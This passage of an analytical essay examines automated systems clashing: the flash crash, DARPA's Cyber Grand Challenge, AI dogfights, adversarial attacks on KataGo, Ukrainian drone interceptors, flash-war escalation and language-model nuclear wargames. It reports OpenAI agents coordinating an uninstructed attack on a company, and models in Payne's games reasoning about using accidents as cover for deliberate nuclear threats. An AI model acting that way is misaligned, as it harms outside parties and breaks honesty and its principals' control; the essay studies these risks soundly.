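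The high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, but in the minutes before the trading pause, long-term investors were trying to sell about 30,000 more than other long-term investors wanted to buy. In an earlier version of the study, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders didn't cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding immediate trades ahead of everyone else. This is close to a pure case of emergent behaviour, since the programs behaved the same way on the Thursday of the crash as they had the day before.

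Their statistical test found no clear change in behaviour, but that doesn't prove that nothing changed. The regulators also based part of their account on an early draft of this study, so the agreement between the two shouldn't count as independent confirmation. Researchers also disagree about how the fund's program traded. Nanex, a market data company, argues that the program never placed orders that would trade immediately. Menkveld and Yueshen, who studied its trades, found that half its orders were market orders, which trade immediately at the best price available.

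In 2015 British police arrested a new suspect in the crash, Navinder Sarao, at the request of the United States. Sarao, who traded from his parents' home, used a program to place large sell orders that he intended to cancel. This trick, known as spoofing, makes other traders think more people want to sell than really do. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) puts his false orders at 20% to 29% of all offers to sell E-minis on the day of the crash. Sarao admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance between sellers and buyers.

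The British judge who approved Sarao's extradition wrote that the crash could not "on any view be laid wholly or mostly" at his door. An American court later gave him a year of home detention. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) says only that his trades "may have contributed" to the crash.

The timing partly supports the judge. Sarao's program cancelled its orders at 2:40, about a minute before the steepest fall began, though the orders may already have scared buyers away. American prosecutors also cited about 400 days of his trading, and only one of those days is known for a crash.

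The other factors weren't new either. The fund had sold as many contracts before, and high-frequency traders passed contracts around quickly every day. On 6 May these factors coincided in a market already short of buyers. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit". Anyone testing the factors one at a time would probably have found nothing alarming.

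### How far war resembles a market

The flash crash is the usual analogy for a flash war, a rapid escalation between automated forces. In both cases, programs with secret rules react to each other faster than people can follow. But markets have several features that limit the damage, and war lacks most of them.

The exchange could stop all E-mini trading at once because every trade went through its computers. In war there is "no rough way to call timeout", as Scharre told 80,000 Hours. Each side can switch off only its own weapons, and a side that does so alone may be attacked while it waits, so military versions of the trading pause would need enemies to cooperate.

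The exchanges could also undo the worst trades that evening, but nobody can undo the sinking of a ship. Even if both governments later agree that it was a mistake, the crew are dead and their country may want revenge.

A price crash also tends to attract buyers looking for cheap shares, and their buying helps to end it. Buyers came back within minutes on 6 May, once they had checked that the prices were real. Few people gain in the same way from stepping between two forces that are shooting at each other. Other governments might try to mediate, but that usually takes days.

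Traders at least see the same prices, while two armed forces see different parts of a battle through different sensors, and each tries to mislead the other. Courts punished Sarao for placing false orders, but in war, using a decoy to make the enemy's software react is normal and lawful.

Other differences between war and trading reduce the risk in war. Weapons are slower than trades. High-frequency traders exchanged 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds, which is shorter than the Vincennes's 17-second delay in launching a missile, and many missiles then fly for minutes. Launchers also run out of ammunition, while traders can pass the same contract back and forth indefinitely.

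Armed forces also have more control than markets over which systems interact. A market connects thousands of firms whose programs already have permission to trade, but a navy can keep its automatic weapons away from the enemy's or leave them on hold, as the Vincennes did with its Phalanx gun. Scharre says the automatic modes of air-defence systems have existed for decades but have seen little use in war. This lowers the immediate risk but also leaves little experience of how two such systems would behave against each other.

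The flash crash is therefore good evidence that programs doing their ordinary jobs can combine to cause serious harm within minutes, but it tells us very little about how often this would happen between armed forces. Research on advanced AI can't yet tell us either because, as Hammond and colleagues acknowledge, groups of advanced AI agents are still rare or work in tightly controlled places such as automated warehouses. The physical limits are the best reason to expect fewer such accidents in war than in trading, but they don't apply to attacks on computer networks, which need no missiles and can be repeated without reloading.

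## AI against AI in cyber defence, air combat and drone warfare

The best-recorded fight between automated systems took place on 4 August 2016, when seven computers in Las Vegas spent more than eight hours attacking each other's software and repairing their own. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, organised the contest, called the Cyber Grand Challenge, because people were too slow at repairing security flaws. DARPA (2016) cited an estimate that a flaw typically went unrepaired for ten months.

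### The Cyber Grand Challenge

Each computer ran its own copies of the same programs, which the organisers had written for the contest and filled with hidden flaws. A computer could attack its rivals' copies and replace its own with repaired versions, called patches. It could also download its rivals' patches and search them for weaknesses. The contest had 96 rounds of about five minutes each.

The fight was fully autonomous. DARPA cut the teams off from their machines beforehand, and when one machine stopped working, the organisers refused to restart it. People had to choose the tactics in advance by writing them into the software.

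Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), who helped to run the contest, explain the scoring in *House Rules*. For each program in each round, a machine earned:

points = 100 × availability × security × attack

Availability ranged from 0 to 1 and fell if the program worked badly or used too much memory or processing time. Security was 2 if no rival broke into the program that round and 1 if any did. Attack was 1 plus the share of the six rivals whose copies the machine broke into.

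Patching a program took it offline for a round, in which it scored no points. Suppose a program works perfectly and scores 200 points in a safe round. Patching it in advance loses those 200 points. A machine that waits for an attack loses 100 points in the round when the attack succeeds and another 200 in the next round, while it installs the patch. Waiting therefore loses 300 points, but only if an attack succeeds, so patching in advance is better only if the chance of a successful attack is above two-thirds.

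In the contest, the machines broke into only 20 of the 82 programs (24%). At that rate, a machine that waited for an attack before patching would have lost 73 points per program on average. This calculation assumes that the machine notices the attack at once and has a working patch ready, but Price and colleagues also concluded that patching only after an attack would have scored higher.

In *the only winning move* (2016), a security specialist who writes as fuzyll estimated from DARPA's data that a machine that did nothing would have had the third-highest score.

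| Machine | Team | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | ForAllSecure | 270,042 |
| Xandra | TECHx | 262,036 |
| Hypothetical machine that did nothing | None | 258,500 |
| Mechanical Phish | Shellphish | 254,452 |
| Rubeus | Deep Red | 251,759 |
| Galactica | CodeJitsu | 247,534 |
| Jima | CSDS | 246,437 |
| Crspy | disekt | 236,248 |

The estimate may be too high, as fuzyll admits, because some attacks that failed against patched programs might have worked against an unpatched one. Each extra break-in would have taken 100 points off the idle machine's score for that round, so 41 would have pushed it down to fourth, still ahead of some active competitors.

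Mayhem, the winning system, was designed to account for patches slowing programs down. Brumley (2018), who led the team that built it, writes in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* that Mayhem produced several patches for a program and tested each one. If a patch slowed the program by more than 5%, Mayhem might leave the flawed original running unless an attack seemed likely.

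Mayhem then crashed after round 40, according to Brumley in IEEE Spectrum's *Mayhem, the Machine That Finds Software Vulnerabilities, Then Patches Them*, but fuzyll says it was idle for only the last 30 or so rounds. In the published scores, Mayhem led Xandra by about 9,000 points after round 40 and won by about 8,000, so Xandra gained only about 1,000 points in the remaining 55 rounds, while Mayhem was doing little or nothing.

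Mayhem's win alone doesn't show how much it owed to good timing rather than good hacking. In *How Shall We Play a Game?*, Bao, Shoshitaishvili, Brumley and colleagues (2017) used a simulation to test timing separately. They took the third-placed machine, Mechanical Phish, and changed only its decisions about when to attack and patch. The original had done both as soon as it could. The new version estimated whether rivals had found each flaw and withdrew patches that lowered its score too much. It scored 268,543, about 14,000 points more than the original, which would have earned second place and another $250,000. Bao and colleagues assumed that the other machines wouldn't have reacted to the change, so the true gain could have been smaller.

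The machines also hindered their rivals and themselves. One team planted a fake flaw that looked easy to attack but that nobody could reach on the contest's hardware, and several rivals wasted attacks on it. Another team's attacks left the victim's computer running an endless loop, which slowed its other programs. When an unrelated program was using up the processor, one machine misidentified good patches as the cause of the delay and removed them.

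An organiser quoted in Campus Technology's *Carnegie Mellon Win Attests to Benefits of Automated Security in DARPA Competition* (2016) said that within five minutes a machine had found and patched a flaw that nobody had planted.

But when Mayhem competed against human teams right afterwards, it came last of 15. It scored 72,047 points against the winners' 113,555, though it was ahead of some teams for two of the three days. Brumley thought people were better at inventing new kinds of attack, while a machine looked only for the kinds its makers had programmed.

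### Cyber attack and defence in 2026

DARPA's next contest, the AI Cyber Challenge of 2023 to 2025, was closer to ordinary security work. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), which describes one of the entries, the new machines used large language models and worked on real open-source software. The teams again lost access to their machines after deployment, but the organisers later checked the patches by hand, as *PatchIsland* (2026) explains.

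These machines earned points for finding and patching flaws rather than for attacking each other, so the contest does not show how automated opponents interact. *SoK* (2026), a review of the contest, concludes that the machines could find and patch flaws in real software at scale but were less reliable than the techniques they used.

Attackers can use similar tools. According to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, the AI company Anthropic says its Mythos Preview model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws with little or no human help. Defenders' tools have started to write patches too, but the article says the tools usually send these to a person for approval. AI agents can also act together in ways their owners didn't plan. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated an attack on another company without being instructed to, and OpenAI took about a week to identify them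 as its own.

The same article gives figures from the Zero Day Clock, a tracker run by security researchers, for the average time from a flaw's announcement to its first known use in an attack. This average fell below a year in about 2021, below a month in 2025, and below both a week and a day in 2026. Its projected average is an hour by the end of 2026 and a minute by 2028. These projections are much weaker evidence than the measurements because they assume the trend continues.

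Mandiant, Google's security company, found that the average time to exploitation in the attacks it investigated in 2025 was minus seven days, according to a summary in Positive Technologies' *M‑Trends 2026 report* (2026). A negative time means that attackers used a flaw before its maker had announced it or released a patch.

The average doesn't show how often this happened. If attackers use nine flaws three days after they are announced and a tenth 97 days before, the average is also minus seven days. A company that patches within two days of an announcement would be safe from the first nine but not the tenth. Faster patching can't protect against a flaw that only the attacker knows about, so defenders also need to notice strange behaviour and limit what an intruder can reach.

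Intruders who break into a network sometimes hand over access to a second group that steals data or demands a ransom. The handover time fell from hours to 22 seconds, according to SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026). This covers only the handover, and the second group may still need much longer to reach other computers.

The fall in handover time isn't necessarily due to AI either. Mandiant attributes the quick handovers to groups working together directly, whereas intruders used to advertise access on underground markets. The groups can agree on a deal before the break-in. The effect on defenders is similar, because a minor alert may become a serious attack during an analyst's lunch break.

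Other attackers benefit from moving slowly. The median time that intruders stayed undetected rose from 11 days to 14 in the same period, which Mandiant puts down largely to spies and to North Koreans working undercover as IT staff. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) adds that some spies target routers and similar devices, which often lack the software that would detect them, so a fast defence may have no alert to respond to.

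### AI pilots

In August 2020, DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which AI programs from eight teams flew simulated F-16 fighters against each other. The winning program, from the small company Heron Systems, then fought an experienced F-16 pilot in the simulator and won all five fights.

The program flew and fired without help, but the fight was simpler than a real one. The aircraft had only guns, and the program received exact data on its opponent's position, which a real pilot has to work out from sight and sensors. Fast, precise aiming was a large advantage here. Two jets flying straight at each other, each at 200 metres a second, close 800 metres in two seconds, so a pilot has very little time to line up a shot.

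The program used this advantage by firing head-on at close range, which training rules forbid because the aircraft might collide. A collision in a simulator kills nobody, so the 5–0 score came partly from a tactic that the human pilot had been trained to avoid. The tactic could still be useful in combat, because an air force might accept the risk of a collision for a cheap uncrewed aircraft, though not for a crewed F-16.

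DARPA and the US Air Force then tested AI pilots in flight, using a modified F-16 called the X-62A. In 2023 it flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Software controlled the X-62A's manoeuvres, but safety pilots on board could take over at any time. The software had to follow the pilots' training rules, including limits on how close the aircraft could come, which ruled out the close head-on attacks seen in the simulator. Neither aircraft fired real weapons.

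White cites these flights as evidence that software can position an aircraft by anticipating what a human pilot will do. But he gives no scores, and the organisers didn't announce who won, so the flights are better evidence that the software could control a real jet safely near another one than that it could beat a good pilot.

Later tests have moved towards longer distances, where pilots fire missiles at aircraft they can't see. In 2025 the Swedish aircraft maker Saab and the German company Helsing tested an AI program in a Gripen E fighter. They said the program flew the aircraft and signalled when to fire, leaving the pilot to decide whether to fire.

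### Beating a superhuman Go program

Heron's human opponent had only five fights to look for a weakness, but researchers had much longer to find one in KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports that a second program, trained to beat KataGo, won more than 97% of its games against it.

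The second program is not good at Go. In its best-known attack, it lets KataGo build a large ring of stones around a small group, then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late, and it usually loses the game because it has lost so many stones. Human experts can learn this trick and beat KataGo without a computer's help. KataGo calculates much faster than they do, but it evaluates the position wrongly, so its speed doesn't reliably prevent the loss.

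KataGo's developers trained it on examples of the attack, but Wang and colleagues found that the underlying weakness remained. In 2024 Tom Tseng, one of the team, and others tested three defences: training on hand-made positions, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different kind of neural network. Some stopped the old attacks, but newly trained attackers still won most of their games against each version.

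Secrecy partly protects military AI from the kind of attack that beat the Go program KataGo. Anyone can download KataGo and practise against it as often as they like, while an enemy usually can't practise against a secret weapon. But the attack on KataGo also worked against other strong Go programs without further training, so an enemy might be able to practise on a similar system. An enemy can also collect crashed drones, copy their software and test it at leisure.

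### Interceptors and attack drones in Ukraine

Russia attacks Ukrainian cities with Shaheds, long-range drones of Iranian design that explode on impact. Ukraine shoots down some of them with small interceptor drones, which cost much less than air-defence missiles. In June 2026 RBC-Ukraine's *Украинские дроны начали самостоятельно сбивать "Шахеды"* cited Reuters figures showing that interceptors had brought down about 1,500 drones. That total includes drones brought down by manually steered interceptors, so it doesn't measure how well autonomous ones work.

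Ukraine's defence minister at the time, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced a more automated system that month, after combat tests in the Kharkiv region. The system automates 95% of an interception, according to Censor.NET's *Ukrainian interceptor drones are already autonomously shooting down Shaheds*. The operator watches the targets move, picks one and orders the strike. The software then flies the interceptor to the target, recognises the Shahed and steers into it.

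Fedorov didn't explain what the 95% measures or give a success rate. The remaining 5% includes the choice of target, so the word "autonomously" in the headline is misleading. The Pentagon would call the system semi-autonomous.

Another interceptor, the JEDI, may be more autonomous. Ukraine's defence ministry approved it in March 2026, and Dagens' *The JEDI Strikes Back* reports that it can identify, follow and attack targets by itself once in the air. Operators still control its missions from the ground, and officials haven't said how often it is allowed to choose its own target.

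The label "AI against AI" also overstates what a basic Shahed does. It flies a programmed route to fixed coordinates and doesn't react to an interceptor. Engineers on the two sides do most of the reacting to each other, whereas in Las Vegas the computers did so themselves.

Ukraine's mobile fire groups, which drive around with guns to shoot down drones, used to have about a minute to react. Against Russia's faster, jet-powered Shaheds, they may have only six seconds, as Katola (2026) reported in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills*.

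Fixed preparation time can explain why reaction time fell tenfold when the drones are only about three times as fast. Suppose a crew first spots a drone 4 km away and needs 18 seconds to get ready. An ordinary Shahed flying at 185 km/h covers that distance in 78 seconds, which leaves the crew 60 seconds to react. At 600 km/h, roughly the top speed of the jet version, it takes 24 seconds, which leaves six. Preparation's share of the available time rises from about a quarter to three quarters.

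The jets are a problem for older interceptors too. The JEDI flies at just over 350 km/h, so it can catch an ordinary Shahed from behind but not a jet at full speed. It would have to meet the jet head-on or cross its path. In a head-on approach, the two would close at about 950 km/h. If the interceptor's camera recognised the jet at 500 metres, there would be less than two seconds to correct the course, too little time for a person watching a video link.

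The Ukrainian response took more than three months, even counting only from June 2026, when two manufacturers presented interceptors for the jet-powered drones. Individual steps took weeks. By 30 August, Ukraine had four candidates after field tests, according to NV's *Khmara* (2026). By 22 September, one new interceptor had made its first kills and was heading for mass production.

Jamming has led to a similar exchange. A pilot steers a small attack drone by radio, so a jammer near the target can make it miss. Drone makers responded with AI terminal guidance, which lets the drone reach a target without the radio link once the pilot has marked it. White says that mass-produced Ukrainian drones now do this under heavy jamming, though he cites no source. Both sides also fly drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect, so the pilot can keep control until impact.

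In late 2026, software often handles the flight to the target and the last seconds of an attack, while people usually choose the target. There are exceptions, such as Russia's V2U, but most of the evidence comes from governments and manufacturers, who may exaggerate what their weapons can do. Ukrainian intelligence might also have reason to exaggerate a Russian threat.

### Faster engagement or faster adaptation?

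In these contests, except for the simulated dogfights, the speed of adaptation seems to have usually mattered more than the speed of a single engagement. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows when this should be true. Suppose interceptors stop 80% of attack drones until the enemy changes the drones' design, then only 20% until the defenders adapt. The table shows the average share they stop, and how much it would improve with better engagement or faster adaptation.

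| | Enemy changes design every 12 weeks | Enemy changes design every two years |
|---|---|---|
| Stops 80%, takes 10 weeks to adapt | 30% | 74% |
| Stops 90%, takes 10 weeks to adapt | 32% | 83% |
| Stops 80%, takes 4 weeks to adapt | 60% | 78% |

When the enemy changes design every 12 weeks, faster adaptation doubles the defenders' success, but better interception hardly helps. Better interception helps more when the enemy changes design every two years. The war in Ukraine seems closer to the first case, and a navy defending against a missile that has been in service for decades is closer to the second.

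Defenders still need a minimum engagement speed. A crew with six seconds to shoot can't make up for being slow with a better design next month. Attackers can raise that minimum by adapting, as Russia did when it fitted jet engines to its drones and ordinary fire groups became too slow.

Adapting as quickly as possible isn't always best either. Mechanical Phish lost points by installing unnecessary patches, and a drone unit can make the same mistake if it keeps replacing equipment that its crews have only just learned to use.

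Automation could shorten some of these cycles because engineers can copy new recognition software to thousands of interceptors much faster than they can retrain thousands of crews. But an update may also spread a new weakness to every interceptor at once, and better software can't help a 350 km/h drone catch a 600 km/h jet from behind.

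## Escalation faster than leaders can intervene

If the automated forces of two countries at peace started shooting at each other, the fighting could escalate before people could step in. This scenario, called a flash war, is so far only theoretical. It is more frightening than the competition between Ukrainian and Russian drones and interceptors, which began when the two countries were already at war.

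### The argument and its premises

The flash-war argument has five premises:

1. The automated forces of two rival countries are within reach of each other.
2. Each force may answer an attack without asking anyone.
3. Each answer provokes another that is at least as strong.
4. The exchange does serious damage before people can understand it and stop it.
5. The damage commits both governments to fight.

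If all five hold, a malfunction could start a war that nobody chose. Scharre bases the idea on the 2010 flash crash. *When Speed Kills* (2019), an article by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, examines how speed affects deterrence. GovAI's outline of a talk on the subject, *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, lists arms races, crisis instability and wartime escalation among the topics.

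In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), Altmann and Sauer, two German researchers who favour a ban on autonomous weapons, imagine two swarms of armed drones close together during a severe political crisis. Each swarm's software has a split second to respond to signs of an attack, because the enemy may destroy a swarm that waits. The software might mistake a glint of sunlight for a rocket's flame, or a sudden turn by the other swarm for the start of an attack. If it fired in response, the other swarm would then have a real attack to respond to.

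Large swarms make such mistakes likely even if each drone is reliable. Suppose a drone misreads something harmless as an attack once in 10,000 hours. Two swarms of 1,000 drones each would together produce a false alarm about every five hours, or about 34 in a week. Engineers could require several drones to agree before any of them fires, but this helps much less if they all run the same software and see the same glint.

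The second premise matters because soldiers can follow vague orders. An officer can tell them to defend themselves but not start a war, and they will usually work out what that means in the situation they face. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that he wasn't sure AI would understand the consequences as they do. He thought adding a lot of autonomy to a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis would make escalation more likely.

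Whether one shot leads to a skirmish or a war depends on the third premise. Suppose Blue's software fires 1.5 shots on average for each one it detects, and Red's fires 0.6. Each round trip multiplies the shooting by 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9, so it gradually dies out. If an update raises Red's figure to 0.8, the multiplier becomes 1.2, and after 20 round trips each burst is about 38 times as large as the first. At three seconds per round trip, that takes one minute. Altmann and Sauer think people need a few minutes to deliberate. Neither side can calculate the multiplier from its own rule alone, as with the two booksellers' pricing programs. Ammunition would eventually run out, but people might have died by then.

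The fifth premise is about politics, and it is the least certain. Governments have sometimes accepted that an attack was a mistake.

### When speed rewards striking first

A flash war would be an accident, but fast weapons could also encourage deliberate attacks. A government that expects an attack may want to strike first. Altmann and Sauer think swarms would strengthen this temptation because they put no pilots at risk, cost little and are hard to stop when they attack from many directions. They don't think any one of these features would change much on its own.

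A simple calculation shows how the temptation works. Let *F* be what a government expects to lose in a war if it strikes first, and *S* what it expects to lose if the enemy does. Let *q* be the probability that the enemy is about to strike. If the enemy isn't, assume that waiting costs nothing. Striking first then has the lower expected loss if:

*q* > *F* / *S*

If *F* is 40 and *S* is 100, the government does better by striking when it thinks an attack is more than 40% likely. If enemy swarms could destroy its airfields and headquarters in the first few minutes, *S* might rise to 200, and the threshold would fall to 20%. The enemy can do the same calculation, so each side has more reason to fear the other.

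Speed can also make waiting safer. Automatic defences that stop most of a surprise attack reduce *S*. A rule of retaliating within seconds could also discourage attackers, since they couldn't expect to destroy the other side's weapons before it used them. But the same rule makes false alarms much more dangerous, which can make accidental war more likely.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) counts speed and accidents among the risks of AI, but thinks its effect on nuclear stability will fundamentally depend on second-strike forces, the weapons that would survive an attack and could retaliate. If both sides have missiles on hidden submarines, the side that strikes first still suffers retaliation. *F* is then almost as large as *S*, and striking first makes sense only for a government that is nearly certain it will be attacked.

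Altmann and Sauer worry that swarms could weaken this protection by threatening missile submarines and nuclear command systems. They add that even if an attacker had little confidence in such a strike, the possibility alone would make nuclear powers more nervous.

### What a few minutes were worth in 1983

Nuclear false alarms are the best evidence of what delay can achieve. Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren sounded in a Soviet bunker and the word "Launch" appeared on a screen, according to the World Economic Forum (2018). Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty. Scharre writes that the computer reported one American missile heading for the Soviet Union, then four more.

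Petrov knew that the satellite warning system was new, and he didn't entirely trust it. He also thought an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He called the radar stations, which should have been able to detect missiles coming over the horizon, but they had detected nothing. Petrov later said he had thought the chance of a real attack was about 50%, but he told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning.

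Suppose he put the chance of a real attack at 50% before he called the radar stations, and that the radars would by then have detected a real attack 95% of the time. The stations had detected nothing, which should have lowered his estimate to about 5%. A machine programmed to retaliate on the satellite warning alone would have acted before anyone had this evidence.

Petrov may not have been the last safeguard, because his superiors might also have doubted a warning of five missiles. Altmann and Sauer point to other false alarms on both sides, including one from sunlight reflected off clouds and another from a training tape loaded into the warning system by accident. People checked each time and found the mistake. They had time because bombers and cruise missiles took hours to arrive, and ballistic missiles took 10 to 30 minutes. Historians can study only a world in which none of these alarms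 led to nuclear war, so they can't tell from the record how reliable people are.

Faster software could give leaders more time to decide. If it confirmed an attack in two minutes instead of eight, they would have six more minutes. Scharre thinks there is a legitimate case for using AI this way if it also makes the information more reliable. Armed forces can speed up observation without speeding up the decision to fire.

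The supervisor of a drone swarm might gain little by waiting. If two swarms are 300 metres apart, a drone flying at 100 km/h crosses the gap in 11 seconds, which doesn't leave the supervisor enough time to call anyone. The first reliable sign of an attack may be the loss of some drones. But losing drones is much less serious than losing a nuclear arsenal, so a government could accept the loss and find out what happened before responding. Accepting the loss would be harder if the swarm were protecting a ship with 300 people on board.

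### A wargame with automated fleets

RAND, an American research organisation, tested some of these ideas in a wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), the study's lead author, Yuna Wong, describes the game's setting as a future in which China dominates its region while the United States, Japan and South Korea try to counterbalance it. Every side in the game had AI and autonomous weapons.

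The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese institute, published an account of the moves. The United States began with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's AI decision-support system. The attack had little effect because the carrier wasn't very modern. American and Japanese ships, with their missile defences fully automatic, then held exercises around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. China only watched the exercises.

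China next followed its AI's instructions and sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players thought this was pointless, and the blockade failed. China then began unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When the allies sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The first deaths came when the allies sank a crewed Chinese submarine.

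China responded with a large missile attack on the fleets near the islands. After suffering damage and casualties, the allies withdrew out of range, and China declared victory. The American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese carriers next.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to unintended escalation, and Wong said the machines had escalated in ways people didn't expect and couldn't manage. But the sequence of moves in the wargame is better evidence that people may misunderstand a machine's purpose than that speed caused the escalation. The one-ship blockade puzzled the Americans because it seemed pointless, and a slower decision to send the ship wouldn't have made it any clearer. The allies also had time to decide that China's behaviour was unacceptable before they sank the submarine.

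RAND thought escalation was least likely when people made the decisions and machines did most of the fighting, and most likely when machines made the decisions and people were in the line of fire. The United States and Japan were closer to the safer arrangement and China to the riskier one, but China's arrangement also let it decide when to escalate while the allies reacted. A government might therefore think that caution would lose it the initiative.

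One game can reveal a possibility nobody had considered, but not how likely it is. Different players might have ignored the blockade or spared the submarine. An article in War on the Rocks argues that researchers should run wargames more like experiments, with controlled conditions and many repetitions.

### Language models in nuclear crises

Other researchers have replaced the human players with language models. Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with more than 100 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended strongly on the scenario's wording. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because they tested models that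 are several generations old.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the most detailed later experiment. Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action that didn't have to match it. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and neither model saw the other's choice before making its own.

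Twelve of the games had a deadline, a known turn after which the side that was behind would lose. The results, leaving out the three games in which a model played against itself, were:

| Model | Without a deadline | With a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 wins, 0 losses (100%) | 2 wins, 4 losses (33%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 wins, 4 losses (0%) | 6 wins, 2 losses (75%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 win, 3 losses (25%) | 3 wins, 5 losses (38%) |

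GPT-5.2 mostly avoided using nuclear weapons in games without a deadline, but used at least battlefield nuclear weapons in every game that had one. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 and, in its written reasoning, interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened a full-scale nuclear strike and won.

These samples are small. If deadlines made no difference and Claude's eight wins fell at random among its 12 games, Claude would win all six games without a deadline about 3% of the time. The change in GPT-5.2's results is just as unlikely to be due to chance, but it isn't independent evidence, because half of Claude's games were against GPT-5.2. With deadlines, Claude's record fell from 3–0 to 0–3 against GPT-5.2, but only from 3–0 to 2–1 against Gemini. Payne acknowledges that each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so he can't fully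 separate its effect from that of the rest of the scenario.

Turns don't measure clock time. The models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning, or nearly 1,200 words each per turn, so they weren't skipping deliberation to save time. The experiment tested how they behaved as the end of a game approached. A model losing on the last turn had nothing left to protect, whereas a real leader who used nuclear weapons at a deadline would have to face the consequences.

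The random accidents are more relevant to flash wars. The simulation sometimes replaced a model's action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew the escalation was unintended. At least one accident occurred in 86% of the games. Accidents can be rare per decision and still be likely over a long crisis. Games averaged about 16 turns, or 32 decisions between the two players, so an accident rate of about 6% per decision would be enough to produce this result.

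The models sometimes tried to exploit their own accidents. In one game, Claude reasoned that an accident might provide cover for deliberate nuclear threats, because the opponent would see both as part of one strategy. After another accident, GPT-5.2 proposed exploiting its opponent's new belief that GPT-5.2 was unpredictable. If governments behaved this way, an honest explanation of a malfunction would be hard to believe.

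GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war in two games. In his main text, Payne attributes both outcomes to accidents, writing that the model had chosen a final warning in one game and a large but limited nuclear campaign in the other. In several footnotes, he writes instead that it chose all-out war. The main text better fits GPT-5.2's reasoning in the second game, which described strikes "strictly limited to military targets". If the main text is right, an accident escalated an already extreme choice to all-out war.

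Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and attacks, and no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. No country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, so these models seem to be a poor guide to what human leaders would do. In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Payne acknowledges that nobody is giving ChatGPT the nuclear codes. He thinks the results still matter because armed forces are starting to use AI to advise people.

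Leo Keay is more sceptical, writing in RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* that the King's College results offer only limited insight into how real crises would escalate. He ran his own simulations hundreds of times under varying conditions, including a war between the United States and China over Taiwan in 2030. Nuclear use tended to occur when a side was about to lose a regional war, and it usually stayed limited. Most conflicts ended in stalemate, a pause or bargaining.

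Keay did not replicate Payne's study. He gave his model military doctrine and historical cases and required it to weigh escalation against restraint, which may itself have encouraged restraint. His article gives no figures for how often each outcome occurred. All-out nuclear war was rare in both studies, but their results can't show how a newer model would behave in either setting. Developers have since replaced all three models Payne tested.

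### Could governments avoid or forgive a flash war?

No flash war has ever happened, but this is weak evidence against the risk because large automated forces have hardly ever faced each other during a crisis. Even ten such crises without an accident wouldn't be very reassuring. If each crisis carried a 26% risk of an accident, all ten would still pass safely about 5% of the time.

A better objection is that governments have to deploy these forces and authorise them to fire. The Belfer Center at Harvard thinks the United States is unlikely to use fully autonomous weapons against a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, partly because senior policymakers would worry about escalation. Governments could also keep automated forces apart or require a person to approve the first shot. Breaking Defense (2024) reports that experts in a tabletop game favoured safety rules for American drones and uncrewed ships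 even if China refused to follow them.

This makes a flash war less likely, but a crisis may push governments to give their systems more autonomy. Players in the RAND game changed their systems' autonomy settings to signal resolve. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because people have less control over them. A leader might therefore authorise automatic fire to look determined, expecting never to need it. This caused no immediate trouble in the RAND game, because China did nothing more than watch the exercises that used fully automatic defences, but an opponent might not always show such restraint.

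Governments can also treat a clash as an accident. The United States didn't go to war with Iraq over the attack on the USS Stark, and Iran didn't start a wider war after the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. If governments can hold back after mistakes on that scale, they could presumably do the same after losing some drones.

Wong and her colleagues had considered a future in which robots destroyed each other and nobody cared. In their game, the first human deaths "really raised the temperature", and the players behaved differently afterwards. The cargo ship and aircraft may also have seemed safe to attack because they had no crew, which helped the conflict escalate to the point of human deaths. Uncrewed forces could therefore make the first clash easier to forgive but also more likely.

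The Stark and Vincennes attacks were both over before governments had to decide how to respond. But a government whose ships are still under attack has to decide whether to believe the other side's explanation while the damage gets worse. An ambassador might truthfully say that their country's drones are malfunctioning and engineers are trying to stop them, but a country attacking deliberately could say the same thing to delay the response.

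## Competitive pressure to delegate, and attempts to set limits

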